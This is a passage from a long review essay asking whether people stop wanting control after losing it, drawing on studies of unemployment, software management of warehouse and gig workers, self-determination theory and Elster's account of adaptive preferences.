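Rampell also concluded that "it is hope that keeps people unhappy while unemployed." A man of 58 who might still find a job has to keep trying and failing, but at 65 he can stop. This resembles Laurin's finding that people make peace with a restriction once it is certain. But a man who retires can stop looking without shame, while one who gives up at 40 is still unemployed in his own eyes and everyone else's. Nothing in the German data suggests that giving up would bring him the same relief.

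Nobody has run a comparable test for disability. In the newer British survey, lost work and lower income accounted for roughly 35 to 41% of the fall in well-being. The rest could come from pain, fear, giving up things people loved or needing help to get dressed, and only the last is clearly a loss of control.

### Feeling better and still minding

Recovered well-being is not good evidence that a wish has faded. Five years after their wives died, widowers in the German panel were at least as satisfied as before, but this does not mean they had stopped wishing their wives were alive. Some direct evidence that wishes persist comes from the economist Richard Easterlin, cited by Clark and colleagues, who found that people's hopes for marriage and children did not adjust completely to the lives they had.

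Judging only by behaviour can just as easily lead to the opposite mistake. Karl may stop applying for jobs in his second year out of work and still score a full point lower on well-being in his fifth year than he did before he lost his job. Someone who knew only that he had stopped applying would think he had got used to not working. His low score would be evidence against that, but it would not prove that he still wanted a job.

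## Do workers get used to being managed by software?

Suppose Karl eventually finds a job in a warehouse. He has an income and an occupation again, but a scanner shows him which item to fetch next, and a computer records how long he takes. Researchers call it algorithmic management when software replaces a human supervisor in assigning tasks or in monitoring, rating or disciplining workers. Karl gives up control only during his shift and can get it back by resigning, so he is much freer than a prisoner or a care-home resident.

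### How software manages a driver and a warehouse worker

A driver for a ride-hailing company such as Uber decides when to log in, but the company's software chooses which trips to offer and sets a price that can change with demand. It records how quickly the driver responds, how many offers he accepts and how many trips he completes, and passengers rate him. *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time* (Batu, Alan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such measures can affect a worker's income and access to jobs. The company can also restrict or close his account automatically, and he may never learn why. If he gets fewer offers one week, he can't easily tell whether he caused it, so he may have some control without knowing how to use it.

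Amazon's warehouses combine software with managers on the floor. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how the system looks to American workers. A picker, who fetches items from the shelves, starts by scanning her badge, which links everything she does to her. Her scanner or screen shows an item and its location. She scans the location and the item, then gets her next instruction. The software times the gap between scans and calculates her rate, the number of items she handles per hour.

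Workers said that new pickers had to pick just over 200 items an hour, and that the rate rose to 420 in the busiest seasons, which leaves under nine seconds for each item. One worker recalled that a manager would treat even 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance unless there was a good excuse.

If a picker scans nothing for a few minutes, the software records "time off task", and a manager may ask what she was doing, then clear the record or give her a warning. Workers who keep missing the rate can lose their jobs, and one interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. The records are often wrong, for example when a scanner logs someone out or a conveyor belt stops, so some workers thought it important to stay on good terms with their managers. Like Margaret, who depends on her carers, they have a practical reason not to complain.

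### How many people work this way

Surveys of workers and surveys of managers give very different figures. *A new world of work*, a report by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, gives results from its 2024 survey of workers. In that survey, 17% said that a computer program monitored their performance to at least some extent, 16% that a program allocated their tasks, and 10% that a program set when they had to work.

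The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six rich countries. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 90% of American managers said their firm provided at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 81% in France and 76% in Italy. These figures are high partly because a firm counts even if it uses one tool on a few employees. About three quarters of the American managers said their firm had ten or more of the 15 tools listed.

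A third survey, by the EU's Joint Research Centre, covered 70,316 people in all EU countries in 2024 and 2025, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. It found that digital monitoring was common, especially of working hours and of when people enter or leave. Algorithmic management was less common, though it is much more common among people who do professional work remotely through online platforms. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a European survey in which three quarters of these workers reported constant time tracking and half said the platform monitored their screens.

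Managers seem to expect workers to object. The OECD found that in five of the six countries, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that firms gave for not adopting these tools.

### What workers do about it

Cheon spent two years studying Amazon workers, mostly by reading three online communities where they talked about the job. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, who had worked there for six months to five years. Few of them openly defied the system, but they knew many ways to trick it.

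Some pickers who got a route with items too far apart logged out for five minutes so that the software gave the route to somebody else. One used the printer on her cart to copy the barcodes for items and shelves, then scanned the copies instead of walking to each shelf. A man who had ten identical books to put away scanned one ten times and shelved them all together. To get a break, workers opened a menu screen that stopped the clock while they went to the bathroom, or asked a friend at the next station to scan something for them.

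These tricks suggest that the workers had not stopped wanting control. The picker with the printer said that, without tricks, pickers have to keep making the same trips just because the computer says so. Nobody had offered her a choice of method, but she found a way to choose her own. But she also said she used tricks because she worried about her rate. Someone who only wanted to keep her job and rest her feet would use the same tricks.

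Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as "work games", an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. While working in a factory, Burawoy saw that workers made a game of beating their quotas. Winning relieved boredom and gave them a sense of achievement, and also led them to produce more for the company. Cheon and Erickson think that Amazon's workers similarly both resist the system and consent to it, and that the company is unlikely to stop tricks that keep productivity figures high.

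If they are right, a game may satisfy part of a worker's wish for control. A man who is proud of beating the scanner has found something he can decide, and he may think less about who set the rate. His wish for control may be as strong as ever but now directed at smaller things. The interviews can't show whether this happened, because Cheon did not interview the same people when they started the job.

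Workers also act together by sharing tricks online, and some join unions or go on strike. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) reports that Uber responded to an early backlash by changing its software to account for decision time and the distance between driver and passenger. Drivers won this change, but that is less than a lasting say in how the software works.

Some workers came to see pickers as management did. Two interviewees who had helped to run operations noticed that they had begun to think of pickers as numbers. One of them, who had to calculate whether her team would meet its targets, disliked this and tried to vary her pickers' work, but on busy days she forgot. She had at least partly adopted her managers' view of her colleagues, much as the inmates Goffman described came to see themselves as the staff did.

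Many interviewees wanted most of all for the company to treat them as people. A kinder manager could do that without giving them any say over the rate. The interviewees may not have cared about the rate, or they may have thought it pointless to ask.

### Few studies follow the same workers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have questioned workers both before software began managing them and for years afterwards, including those who quit.

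Batu and colleagues tried to track feelings over time by analysing 10,000 texts posted in online gig-work communities during 2025. Negative posts outnumbered neutral and positive ones, and frustration, anxiety and anger were among the most common emotions. But the researchers stress that they measured changes in online discussion, not in individuals' feelings. Drivers who have come to accept the app have little reason to post about it, and those who have quit may stop posting too.

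In *Navigating autonomy*, a recent survey of 442 ride-hailing drivers and couriers, those with more autonomy reported greater well-being at work than those with less. This may be partly because contented workers see their jobs as freer, and the survey did not establish whether those with less autonomy still wanted more. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* describes the evidence linking algorithmic management to poorer well-being as fragmented and limited by its methods.

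Some evidence indicates that people behave differently under an AI manager than their opinions would suggest. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which people's experience with AI managers conflicted with a survey whose respondents strongly disapproved of replacing human managers. The review concludes that workers may adapt in practice. It also cites five experiments, some with a live AI manager, in which people felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions. Workers who follow an AI manager's instructions may therefore still dislike having one.

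### When the people who mind most leave

Warehouses and delivery platforms lose many workers every year, so average satisfaction can rise because unhappy workers leave, even if nobody gets used to being managed by software. Suppose a warehouse hires 100 people and asks them, on a scale from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with software setting their pace. Fifty hate it and answer 3, and the other 50 hardly mind and answer 7, so the average is 5. If the first 50 quit, the average rises to 7 although nobody's opinion has changed.

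During the first year, 40 of those who hate it leave, and so do 10 of the others. The remaining 50 workers consist of 10 who answer 3 and 40 who answer 7, so the new average is

(10 × 3 + 40 × 7) / 50 = 6.2.

| | Workers who began at 3 | Workers who began at 7 | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 50 | 50 | 5.0 |
| After a year, if nobody's feelings change | 10 | 40 | 6.2 |
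| After a year, if every remaining worker becomes half a point less satisfied | 10 | 40 | 5.7 |

Average satisfaction has risen by more than a point although nobody has got used to the system. In the last row it has risen even though everyone who stayed likes the system less than before. A researcher could find the mistake by checking the 50 remaining workers' first-day ratings, which already averaged 6.2.

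Dismissals may have a similar effect. If the company dismisses people who can't keep up, the workers who remain will be faster than average, and the rate will bother them less. But some people stay because they have few other job options, and Cheon and Erickson cite research suggesting that this kind of monitoring is especially effective on such workers. They may hate the system and still be there after five years, which would lower the average opinion of it.

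### What decades of supervision do

Software has not managed people long enough for anyone to know how it affects them over a working life, but sociologists have studied close supervision by human bosses for decades. In 1964, researchers interviewed 3,101 employed American men about their work and their outlook on life, and in 1974 they interviewed 687 of them again. Kohn and Schooler (1982), in *Job Conditions and Personality*, used these interviews to ask whether jobs change people or people choose jobs that suit them.

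Kohn and Schooler found that men whose jobs let them use their own judgement came to value self-direction more, and that men who valued it tended to move into such jobs. Men in jobs that left little room for judgement became more conformist. Close supervision, routine work and simple tasks were the three conditions that limited self-direction. To measure how closely the men were supervised, Kohn and Schooler asked questions such as how freely they could disagree with their boss, and whether the boss discussed the work with them or just told them what to do. They believed that people apply the lessons of their job to the rest of their lives, so a man who follows instructions all day at work may decide that following instructions is generally wise.

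Schooler, Mulatu and Oates (2004), in *Occupational Self-Direction, Intellectual Functioning, and Self-Directed Orientation in Older Workers*, returned to the same families and analysed 244 people (166 men and 78 women) who had jobs in both 1974 and 1994–95. People's work and how much they valued self-direction still affected each other. This was as true at ages 58 to 83 as at 41 to 57, so even older workers can change.

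The study relied on people's descriptions of their own supervision, and conformists may describe the same boss differently from rebels. To estimate effects in both directions at once, Schooler and colleagues left out any direct effect of a person's 1974 job on their outlook twenty years later, so they acknowledge that their estimates mix immediate and delayed effects. The sample was small and included only people who were still working. Those people had been more fatalistic in 1974 than the interviewees who had since stopped work, so selection may have affected this study as well.

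It is also unclear how far these researchers measured a wish for control. People rated their agreement with statements, including that children should above all learn to obey their parents and that relying on leaders is the only way to know what to do. Someone who agrees with the second may well be happy for others to decide. But another statement, that things happen outside one's control, measures whether people expect to have control, as Rotter's locus-of-control scale does.

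### Wanting control at work and expecting to have it

Frese, Garst and Fay (2007), in *Making Things Happen*, came closer to measuring the desire for control itself. They surveyed people in Dresden after German reunification, when many East German workers were changing jobs or getting new bosses and machines. They analyzed 268 people who had work in all four rounds of the survey from 1991 to 1995. To measure how much people wanted control at work, they asked, for example, whether people would rather get exact instructions so as to make fewer mistakes.

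The researchers expected that a long period without control would reduce people's desire for it, as Wortman and Brehm's theory implies. They combined this desire with people's expectation of having control and their confidence in their own abilities into a measure called control orientation. Between 1991 and 1995, people whose jobs offered more control and complexity came to score higher on this measure. After adjusting for earlier scores, a difference of one standard deviation in job control and complexity was associated with a difference of 0.41 standard deviations in control orientation.

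That is a large effect, but it may have little to do with the wish for control, because people who get more control at work have good reason to expect more. The average wish for control hardly changed over the four years. Each person's wish was also fairly stable, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.75 between one round and the next.

Frese and colleagues also found that people with a stronger control orientation later had jobs with more control and complexity, either because they moved to new jobs or changed the ones they had. Over four years this effect was 0.31. So if a survey finds that people in tightly managed jobs want less control, one reason may be that those who wanted more have already found other jobs.

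A larger study, *Developing agency through good work* (Wu, Griffin and Parker, 2015), found much smaller effects. It used a national Australian survey that questioned 3,045 employees in 2003, 2004 and 2007. Employees rated how much freedom they had to decide how and when they worked. They also rated statements about their lives, such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me." Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

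People with more autonomy gained a slightly stronger sense of control by the next survey. Each extra point of autonomy predicted a gain of 0.02 points, whether the next survey came one year or three years later. Suppose software starts managing Karl and his autonomy falls from 4 to 1. Wu and colleagues' estimate implies that a year later his sense of control would be 0.06 points lower than otherwise. People's scores typically vary by about one point, so this difference would be too small for people who know Karl to notice.

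The effect would not keep growing at that speed. In the same estimates, about 43% of any unusually high or low score disappears within a year. If that continued, the gap would level off at 0.06 / 0.43, or roughly 0.14 points. This is a rough calculation from a model that covers four years, but it gives little reason to expect a job to destroy someone's belief that they control their life.

Wu and colleagues argue that even a small gain matters, because people with a stronger sense of control tend to be healthier and more successful. They also found that such people later gained autonomy at work. But they measured people's beliefs about their control, not their desire for it, so the study can't show whether workers with little autonomy want less of it. They also relied on workers' own ratings of their autonomy, as Kohn and Schooler did for supervision.

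### A weaker wish, or a quieter one?

Over months or a few years, software seems mainly to change how workers show that they want control. The picker who prints her own barcodes is still trying to run part of her day, and some of the workers who hated the system most have probably left. The Dresden study, which did measure the desire for control, found that it was stable during four years of upheaval, but that study was not about software. The conclusion that workers managed by software still want control also rests partly on 16 people whom Cheon found in online communities, which people who had stopped caring about their work would be unlikely to join.

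Kohn and Schooler's work is the best reason to expect the wish for control to weaken over a longer time. It probably applies better to a warehouse picker, whose work is routine and closely timed, than to a ride-hailing driver, who chooses his hours and finds his own way through traffic. A driver might describe himself to their interviewers as his own boss, although the app records everything he does. The men in their study also worked for human bosses, who could explain a rule or sometimes bend it. Nobody knows whether being managed by software has the same effect on the wish for control.

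Changes of this kind take years, so a worker who quits after six months leaves long before they could have much effect. Quitting protects people only while other jobs offer more control. If most warehouses buy similar software, Karl could resign and end up using the same kind of scanner in his next job.

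## Does a lack of autonomy harm people who do not want it?

Suppose Karl stays at the warehouse for ten years and eventually stops minding the software that manages him. According to self-determination theory, he may still be worse off for being managed this way. The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed the theory, think people need autonomy much as they need vitamins. Someone who doesn't want autonomy could still be harmed by lacking it, just as a sailor with no appetite for fruit could still get scurvy.

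### Needs and desires

Deci and Ryan call an experience a need if people can't thrive without it. In everyday speech, "need" often means a strong desire, as when a child needs a toy for a birthday. A strong desire doesn't prove a need in Deci and Ryan's sense, since people who buy things they badly want don't reliably become happier. People may also need something without wanting it.

*Basic psychological need theory* (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020) lists nine criteria for a basic need, five of them fundamental. The need must be psychological rather than physical, and essential, so that people flourish when they satisfy it and suffer when something frustrates it. It must be part of evolved human nature, and distinct from other needs rather than a by-product of their frustration. It must also hold for everybody, whatever their culture or personality and however much they want it. The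 other four criteria follow from these. A basic need affects many areas of life, shows up in recognisable experiences, leads people to try to satisfy it, and explains why some surroundings are good for people and others bad.

The theory recognises three such needs, and power is not one of them: autonomy, competence (the experience of doing things well) and relatedness (closeness to others). Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that people may want power because they feel "caged" and are trying to make up for a lack of autonomy. If so, some of what looks like a desire for control is a sign that people feel pushed around.

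Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* that people may at first respond to a frustrated need by wanting it, but may come to devalue it if they go without for long enough. They did not test this, and a need that moves people to seek it out should be hard to stop wanting. The idea resembles Wortman and Brehm's account, in which people first resist and then give up, except that in Chen and colleagues' version the harm continues after people stop caring.

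### Autonomy is not control

In self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly and feeling that one's actions reflect who one is. People lack it when they feel pressured, not when they depend on others. A teenager who gladly follows her parents' advice is autonomous, while one whose parents push her to decide for herself may not be. Chen and colleagues cite studies of Belgian, Chinese and Greek adolescents showing that researchers can distinguish acting willingly from making one's own decisions, and that acting willingly is more consistently associated with well-being.

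A person can therefore have autonomy with very little control. In *Are the benefits of autonomy satisfaction and the costs of autonomy frustration*, Van Assche, van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who willingly follows the prison's rules or feels free to tell the staff that he is annoyed, though neither gives him power to change the rules.

The questionnaire that most researchers in this field now use widens the gap. Chen and colleagues, who developed it, included the statement "I feel like I have a real say in the things I do" in their first draft. Chinese students' answers to it did not fit with their answers to the other statements, perhaps because the Chinese wording suggested independence, so it was dropped. The final version asks about a sense of choice and freedom and whether people's decisions reflect what they really want, but not whether they have a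 say.

### How to test whether desire matters

Some psychologists think people benefit mainly, or only, from satisfying the needs they value. To test this, a researcher can measure each person's autonomy (*A*), desire for autonomy (*D*) and well-being (*W*), all in standard deviations from the average, and estimate

*W* = *bA* + *cD* + *eAD* + error.

One extra unit of autonomy is associated with an increase of *b* + *eD* in well-being, where *D* is a person's desire for autonomy in standard deviations from the average. Suppose *b* is 0.5. If *e* is 0, everybody gains 0.5, however much autonomy they want. If *e* is 0.5, someone whose desire is one standard deviation below average gains nothing (0.5 − 0.5), and someone whose desire is one standard deviation above average gains 1 (0.5 + 0.5).

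Van Assche and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that autonomy is good for everybody. In the strong version, everyone benefits equally, so *e* must be 0. In the moderate version, some people may benefit more than others, but everyone gains something from autonomy and is harmed to some extent when it is frustrated.

In the moderate version, the kind of harm can also vary between people. In one study the researchers cite, agreeable adolescents with controlling parents did not behave worse than others, but they had more inward problems, such as anxiety or low mood. This variation is plausible, and a docile care-home resident might likewise grow listless without complaining. But it also makes the claim harder to refute, since a researcher who finds no harm may have looked for the wrong kind.

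### People who want it more and people who want it less

Chen and colleagues, who included Deci and Ryan, first asked 324 Chinese and 359 Belgian adolescents how important autonomy was to them. The importance they gave it made no difference to the link between autonomy and well-being (*e* = 0.01, p = 0.91). But the Chinese answers about autonomy were too inconsistent to support much of a conclusion.

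They then surveyed 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, the United States and Peru, this time measuring how much the students wanted autonomy, and tested their predictions on half of them. Students with more autonomy were more satisfied with their lives (a standardised coefficient of 0.42) and had more energy (0.19), and these links did not differ significantly between the four countries. Students who felt more pressured had more symptoms of depression (0.26). How much students wanted autonomy made no significant difference to how much they benefited from having it (*e* = 0.07, p = 0.09) or were harmed by having it frustrated (0.01, p = 0.80). The 0.07 is not clearly zero, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.15, but it is small beside the benefit of 0.42.

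Van Assche and colleagues got more mixed results in 2018. They surveyed 224 young South African adults and ran 16 tests of whether the link between autonomy, or its frustration, and four measures of well-being depended on how much people wanted or valued autonomy. Five tests found a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one. In all five, people who wanted or valued autonomy more gained more from it or suffered more from its frustration.

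The second sample, 156 mostly male prisoners in Belgium, much more closely resembles people who have lost control. Prisoners who felt more autonomy had more energy (0.29) and rated their quality of life higher (0.30), and those who felt more pressured were more anxious (0.38). How much they desired autonomy made a significant difference in only two of 16 tests. In one, feeling more autonomy was linked to less anxiety only among prisoners who said they strongly desired it. In the other, which measured desire indirectly, feeling pressured was linked to aggression only among prisoners with little desire for autonomy, which neither version of the theory predicted.

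Across both samples, how much people wanted autonomy and how important they considered it explained at most an extra 1 to 4% of the variation in well-being. None of the differences remained significant when the researchers considered autonomy and its frustration together. So the effect of autonomy on well-being may depend on how much people want it, but only slightly.

The table shows how strongly autonomy went with well-being among people whose desire for autonomy was one standard deviation below or above average. It includes only results where this desire made a difference, so it exaggerates how much the desire matters. The last two rows come from a study of unconscious leanings towards autonomy. The units differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row make sense. A dagger marks links too weak to distinguish from zero.

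| Study | What the researchers measured | Link among people who want autonomy less | Link among people who want it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Assche and colleagues, young South Africans | Self-acceptance | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Van Assche and colleagues, young South Africans | Depressive symptoms | −0.20 | −0.57 |
| Van Assche and colleagues, Belgian prisoners | Anxiety | −0.08† | −0.36 |
| Schüler and colleagues, students | Absorption in studying | 0.07† | 0.31 |
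| Schüler and colleagues, inactive adults | Energy | 0.33 | 0.89 |

### Hardly anyone in these studies did not want autonomy

Van Assche and colleagues estimated the benefit of autonomy for South Africans whose desire for it was two standard deviations below average, the nearest they came to people who don't want it. For self-acceptance, the estimate was 0.10, which was not significant, and they concede that people with very little desire for autonomy may be unaffected. But only a handful of the 224 participants can have scored that low. The 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.37, so the benefit could be zero or as much as three quarters of the average.

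In the other comparisons, even people who scored low on desire for autonomy still wanted it. The South Africans rated its importance at 4.45 out of 5 on average, so someone two standard deviations lower would still rate it 3.2, just above the middle of the scale. The prisoners' desire averaged 4.56 out of 5, and two standard deviations lower was 3.3. Researchers can't learn from these prisoners how autonomy affects men who have stopped wanting it, because almost none of them had.

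That average is some of the best evidence that the wish for autonomy persists in prison. The researchers asked the men directly about their desires at that moment, such as the desire to do what they found really interesting. But they asked only once, and about a quarter of the men were still awaiting trial, so some may not have been locked up for long.

Chen's students and the South Africans rated how much they would like their lives to change so that others no longer pressured them. Their answers also cannot distinguish people who already feel free from people who have been under pressure for so long that they have given up on freedom, since both would report no desire for this change. Among Chen's students, those who felt more pressured wanted the change more (a correlation of 0.41), so many of those with little desire probably had all the autonomy they wanted.

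Asking people how important autonomy is avoids this problem, and the pattern reverses. The South Africans who had more autonomy thought it more important (0.28), and those who felt pressured thought it slightly less important (−0.17). This could be because people who can't have autonomy decide that it doesn't matter much, like Elster's fox with the grapes, or because people who value autonomy choose lives that provide it. Desire and importance were almost unrelated (0.04), so a person may long to escape pressure without rating autonomy as important.

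### Wanting without saying so

In *Do Some People Need Autonomy More Than Others?* (2016), Schüler, Sheldon and colleagues argued that researchers had been measuring the wrong kind of desire for autonomy. They wanted to measure how rewarding people find autonomy, which people may be unable to report. So they showed 187 undergraduates pictures, such as a ship's captain or trapeze artists, and gave them four minutes to write a story about each. Trained readers then counted how often the characters chose their own goals or took responsibility for what they did.

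Students who felt freer in their studies became more absorbed in them, but mainly if the stories they wrote about pictures were full of characters who wanted autonomy. This difference between students accounted for only about 2% of the variation in absorption. A second picture test gave almost the same result.

The second experiment involved 127 people who did no regular sport but meant to start. Schüler and colleagues randomly assigned them to imagine one of two coaches. One let them choose how to do an exercise and involved them in deciding how to spend money on equipment. The other made both decisions alone. People who imagined the first coach felt more energetic (4.72 against 3.79 on a seven-point scale). Again, people with a strong leaning towards autonomy benefited more from feeling free, but those with a weak leaning also benefited, about a third as much.

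Scores on an autonomy questionnaire made no difference to the benefit, but the questionnaire mostly asked people how they ran their lives rather than how much they wanted to run them. The Belgian researchers also tried to measure prisoners' desire for autonomy without asking about it directly, by timing how quickly they matched statements such as "I long for choice" with true statements. The results were unrelated to what the prisoners said they wanted, and this measure produced the odd finding about aggression. The story and reaction-time tests probably measure different things.

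Schüler and colleagues follow the older view that people acquire such leanings in early childhood. If so, an adult who loses control should keep the leaning and still miss autonomy, whatever she says she wants. Children who grow up with little freedom might benefit less from autonomy later, though the results suggest they would still benefit somewhat.

### Can long frustration dull the benefit?

In 2010, Arlen Moller, Deci and Andrew Elliot proposed the desensitization hypothesis, which offers another reason why people might gain less from autonomy. Under this hypothesis, people whose needs have been met for years become more sensitive to new satisfactions and more resilient to setbacks, while people whose needs have gone unmet benefit less from new satisfactions and are hurt more by setbacks. A man who leaves prison after fifteen years might therefore enjoy his new choices less than other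 people would, but be hurt more when somebody overrules him.

Van Assche and colleagues cite three findings in support. In Moller's own study, which was about relatedness, people who already felt close to others gained more from a new friendly encounter. In a study of physical education, pupils who took part willingly felt more energised by lessons with more choice than pupils who felt made to attend did. In the third, adolescents whose parents had become more supportive of their autonomy over six years felt freer after a new supportive conversation with them.

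All three fit the hypothesis, but none involved adults who had autonomy and lost it. They also have simpler explanations. A teenager whose parents have always given orders may not trust them when they suddenly ask for an opinion. That would be sensible caution rather than a reduced ability to benefit from autonomy, and it should disappear once the parents have kept their word for a while.

If desensitization is real, experiments that restore control may end too soon to detect a benefit. A care home might let residents plan the menus for a month, find them no happier, and conclude that they never needed a say, when they might need a year to benefit. But supporters of the theory could explain away any result that shows no benefit this way, unless they specify in advance how long recovery takes.

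Radel's Mahjong experiments studied attempts to restore autonomy, but Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe other responses to frustration. Some people hold rigidly to routines that make life feel predictable. Others defy whoever is controlling them, although research following defiant adolescents suggests that they lose touch with their own interests and feel less autonomous over time. Some pursue substitutes such as money, popularity or a perfect body, which tend to disappoint. These people all still want something, but it may no longer be what the theory says they lack.

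### Can anyone thrive without it?

The studies so far have tested whether people with more autonomy tend to do better. The theory's stronger claim is that people cannot thrive without autonomy, however well the rest of their lives are going. Ding and Kuvaas (2025) tested this claim in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, using necessary condition analysis.

A graph can plot each worker's autonomy, from 1 to 5, on the horizontal axis and their energy, from 1 to 7, on the vertical axis. If autonomy is necessary for high energy, the top left corner will be empty, because nobody will have a lot of energy and little autonomy. The effect size, *d*, is the empty area as a share of the whole plot. For example, if nobody with autonomy below 3 scores above 6 for energy, and the rest of the plot is full, the empty area is 2 × 1 = 2, the whole plot is 4 × 6 = 24, and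 *d* is about 0.08. Researchers often treat 0.1 as the smallest effect that matters.

Ding and Kuvaas analysed answers from 550 German employees, and from 417 British and American employees questioned twice, two weeks apart. For energy at work, *d* was 0.27 in the first group and 0.26 in the second, and for enjoying work for its own sake it was 0.23 and 0.21. None of the Germans whose autonomy was below 3 reported the greatest possible enjoyment. That is weaker support than it may seem, because feeling free at work and enjoying it are hard to tell apart in a questionnaire.

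For satisfaction with life as a whole, *d* was only 0.11 and 0.08, even after one outlier was excluded from each group. With those two people included, *d* was 0.07, which was not significant, and exactly 0. A *d* of 0 means that someone who reported the least autonomy was as satisfied with life as anyone. Ding and Kuvaas reasonably argue that a claim about people can allow rare exceptions, and the person may have ticked the wrong box. But the theory rules out a contented person with no autonomy, so excluding one is awkward. Someone may also put up with a controlling job because life at home is good, which would not show that people could thrive with no autonomy anywhere.

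### From students to people who have lost control

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires that people answered once. A cheerful student may notice her freedoms more, and a depressed one may be more likely to agree that her days feel like a chain of obligations, a statement in Chen's scale. Either would link autonomy with well-being even if autonomy had no effect on well-being. The coaching experiment is better evidence of cause, but the coach who offered choices was also more considerate, and participants only imagined being coached.

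No study followed people from before they lost control until after they had stopped wanting it. Applying the theory to such people means assuming that a prisoner who used to care about autonomy is like a student who has always had little interest in it.

The theory also predicts that people are harmed differently when they lack autonomy than when it is frustrated. Vansteenkiste and colleagues use "frustrated" for cases where somebody actively pushes a person around. In Chen's data, students whose needs were unmet had less energy, while those whose needs were frustrated had more symptoms of depression. Margaret's carers are kind and rarely force her to do anything, so according to the theory she should be flat rather than miserable. Staff could easily attribute her flatness to her age.

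Whether a resident who has stopped making her own decisions lacks autonomy depends on how she came to stop. If she chose to let people she trusts manage her money and meals, she may have lost much of her control but none of her autonomy. This fits the aged-care finding that residents with more autonomy were also more willing to rely on staff. Self-determination theory gives no reason to expect such an arrangement to harm her.

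Margaret may instead have stopped caring because nobody ever let her decide. If she now sincerely likes the home's routine, she will agree that her decisions reflect what she really wants, and she will score high for autonomy on the questionnaire. The theory's defenders could reply that her endorsement is not authentic, but they would need a way to recognise authenticity other than asking her, since on Colburn's account she could not tell them what had changed her mind. The measure that supports the theory is therefore least reliable for people whose preferences have adapted.

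## If people stop wanting control, is its loss no longer a harm?

Self-determination theorists think Margaret could be worse off without a say even if she has stopped wanting one, because they count autonomy as a need. Many economists and utilitarian philosophers would disagree. Some of them judge how well a person's life goes by how far she gets what she wants, and others by how content she feels. On either view, losing the choice of breakfast harmed Margaret while she minded, but it no longer harms her once she sincerely stops minding.

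This view leaves the verdict to Margaret rather than to a theorist who thinks she should want more. But it also has an awkward consequence, which Zinke explores in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. We can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference itself so that the two match. Zinke thinks it can sometimes be right to change the preference. A therapist who helps a man to stop longing for his former wife does him a favour. But if satisfaction is all that counts, a care home could choose between offering residents a menu and training them not to want one on price alone.

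### Wants that change behind a person's back

In *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), an essay published the year before the book, Elster explains what is wrong with consulting only people's present wishes. By the fox's own account, he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping him from them.

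Elster also explains why people adapt. Wanting many things one can't have is painful, and something like a drive relieves the pain by changing the wants, without the person intending it. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster doubts that rulers can bring this about on purpose. The subjects adapt because they would find frustration unbearable. Elster thinks character planning can leave a person more satisfied without reducing her autonomy.

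It is hard to tell an autonomous want from one shaped by necessity, and Elster admits that he has no definition of an autonomous want. His essay offers some partial tests. If a person wants something, and knows that she is free to have it and free to refuse it, necessity can't have shaped her want. So a resident who lets the staff choose her breakfast, knowing that she could choose it herself, has not adapted to a lack of choice. But this test is no use for people who have actually lost control. It may also fail when they first get control back, because a habit of mind formed while they had no choice could easily persist.

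When people can't refuse, Elster looks at what else they want. Someone who wants many things she can't have probably doesn't adjust her wants to fit her options. If Margaret still longs for a dog, a trip to the sea and wine with her lunch, it is more believable that she doesn't mind whether she chooses her breakfast.

Elster also tentatively proposes that if someone's preferences are autonomous, a change in her options should not reverse them. If she strictly prefers *x* to *y* with one set of options, she should not strictly prefer *y* to *x* with another. In Elster's example, a free man would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard to being a free civilian, and likes being a prisoner least. Losing his freedom has reversed his ranking of prisoner and guard, which suggests that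 he did not choose the new ranking for himself.

However, the condition has a serious weakness here, because it allows a preference to fade into indifference. A woman who used to prefer governing herself and now doesn't care either way passes the test. Elster even treats indifference between freedom and imprisonment as a possible sign of Stoic self-mastery, when it could just as well be exhaustion. People who have simply learned something may also fail the test, such as a man who finds out that prison is worse than he had imagined.

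Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation by asking whether a new preference lasts when people return to their old circumstances. If a farm labourer moves to the city, comes to prefer it, and still prefers it after returning to the farm, he has probably learned what city life is like. If he goes back to preferring the farm, he has adapted first to the city and then to the farm. By the same reasoning, a resident who plans the menus for six months, loses the job and still wants it has learned something about herself.

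Colburn argues that Elster fails to distinguish adaptation from character planning. He points out that every change of mind has causes, and that most people come to want food or sleep unconsciously without any threat to their autonomy, so neither feature sets adaptation apart. Elster's remaining suggestion is that in character planning, people shape their wants to fit a wish about what to want. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't. If she suppresses her dislike, she has shaped her wants to fit such a wish, but the wish itself may come from oppression. A resident who tells herself that nice old ladies don't make a fuss could be in the same position.

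Colburn's own answer, that adaptation works only while its real explanation stays hidden from the person, handles this case better. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at the resulting preferences and argues that only character planning leaves them coherent. For example, a man might say after a coup that he never cared for elections, then be furious when his chess club stops holding them. He has changed his mind about one case without changing his reasons. An observer could look for this mismatch, but someone who stopped caring about every kind of vote would not show it.

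### Happier and less autonomous

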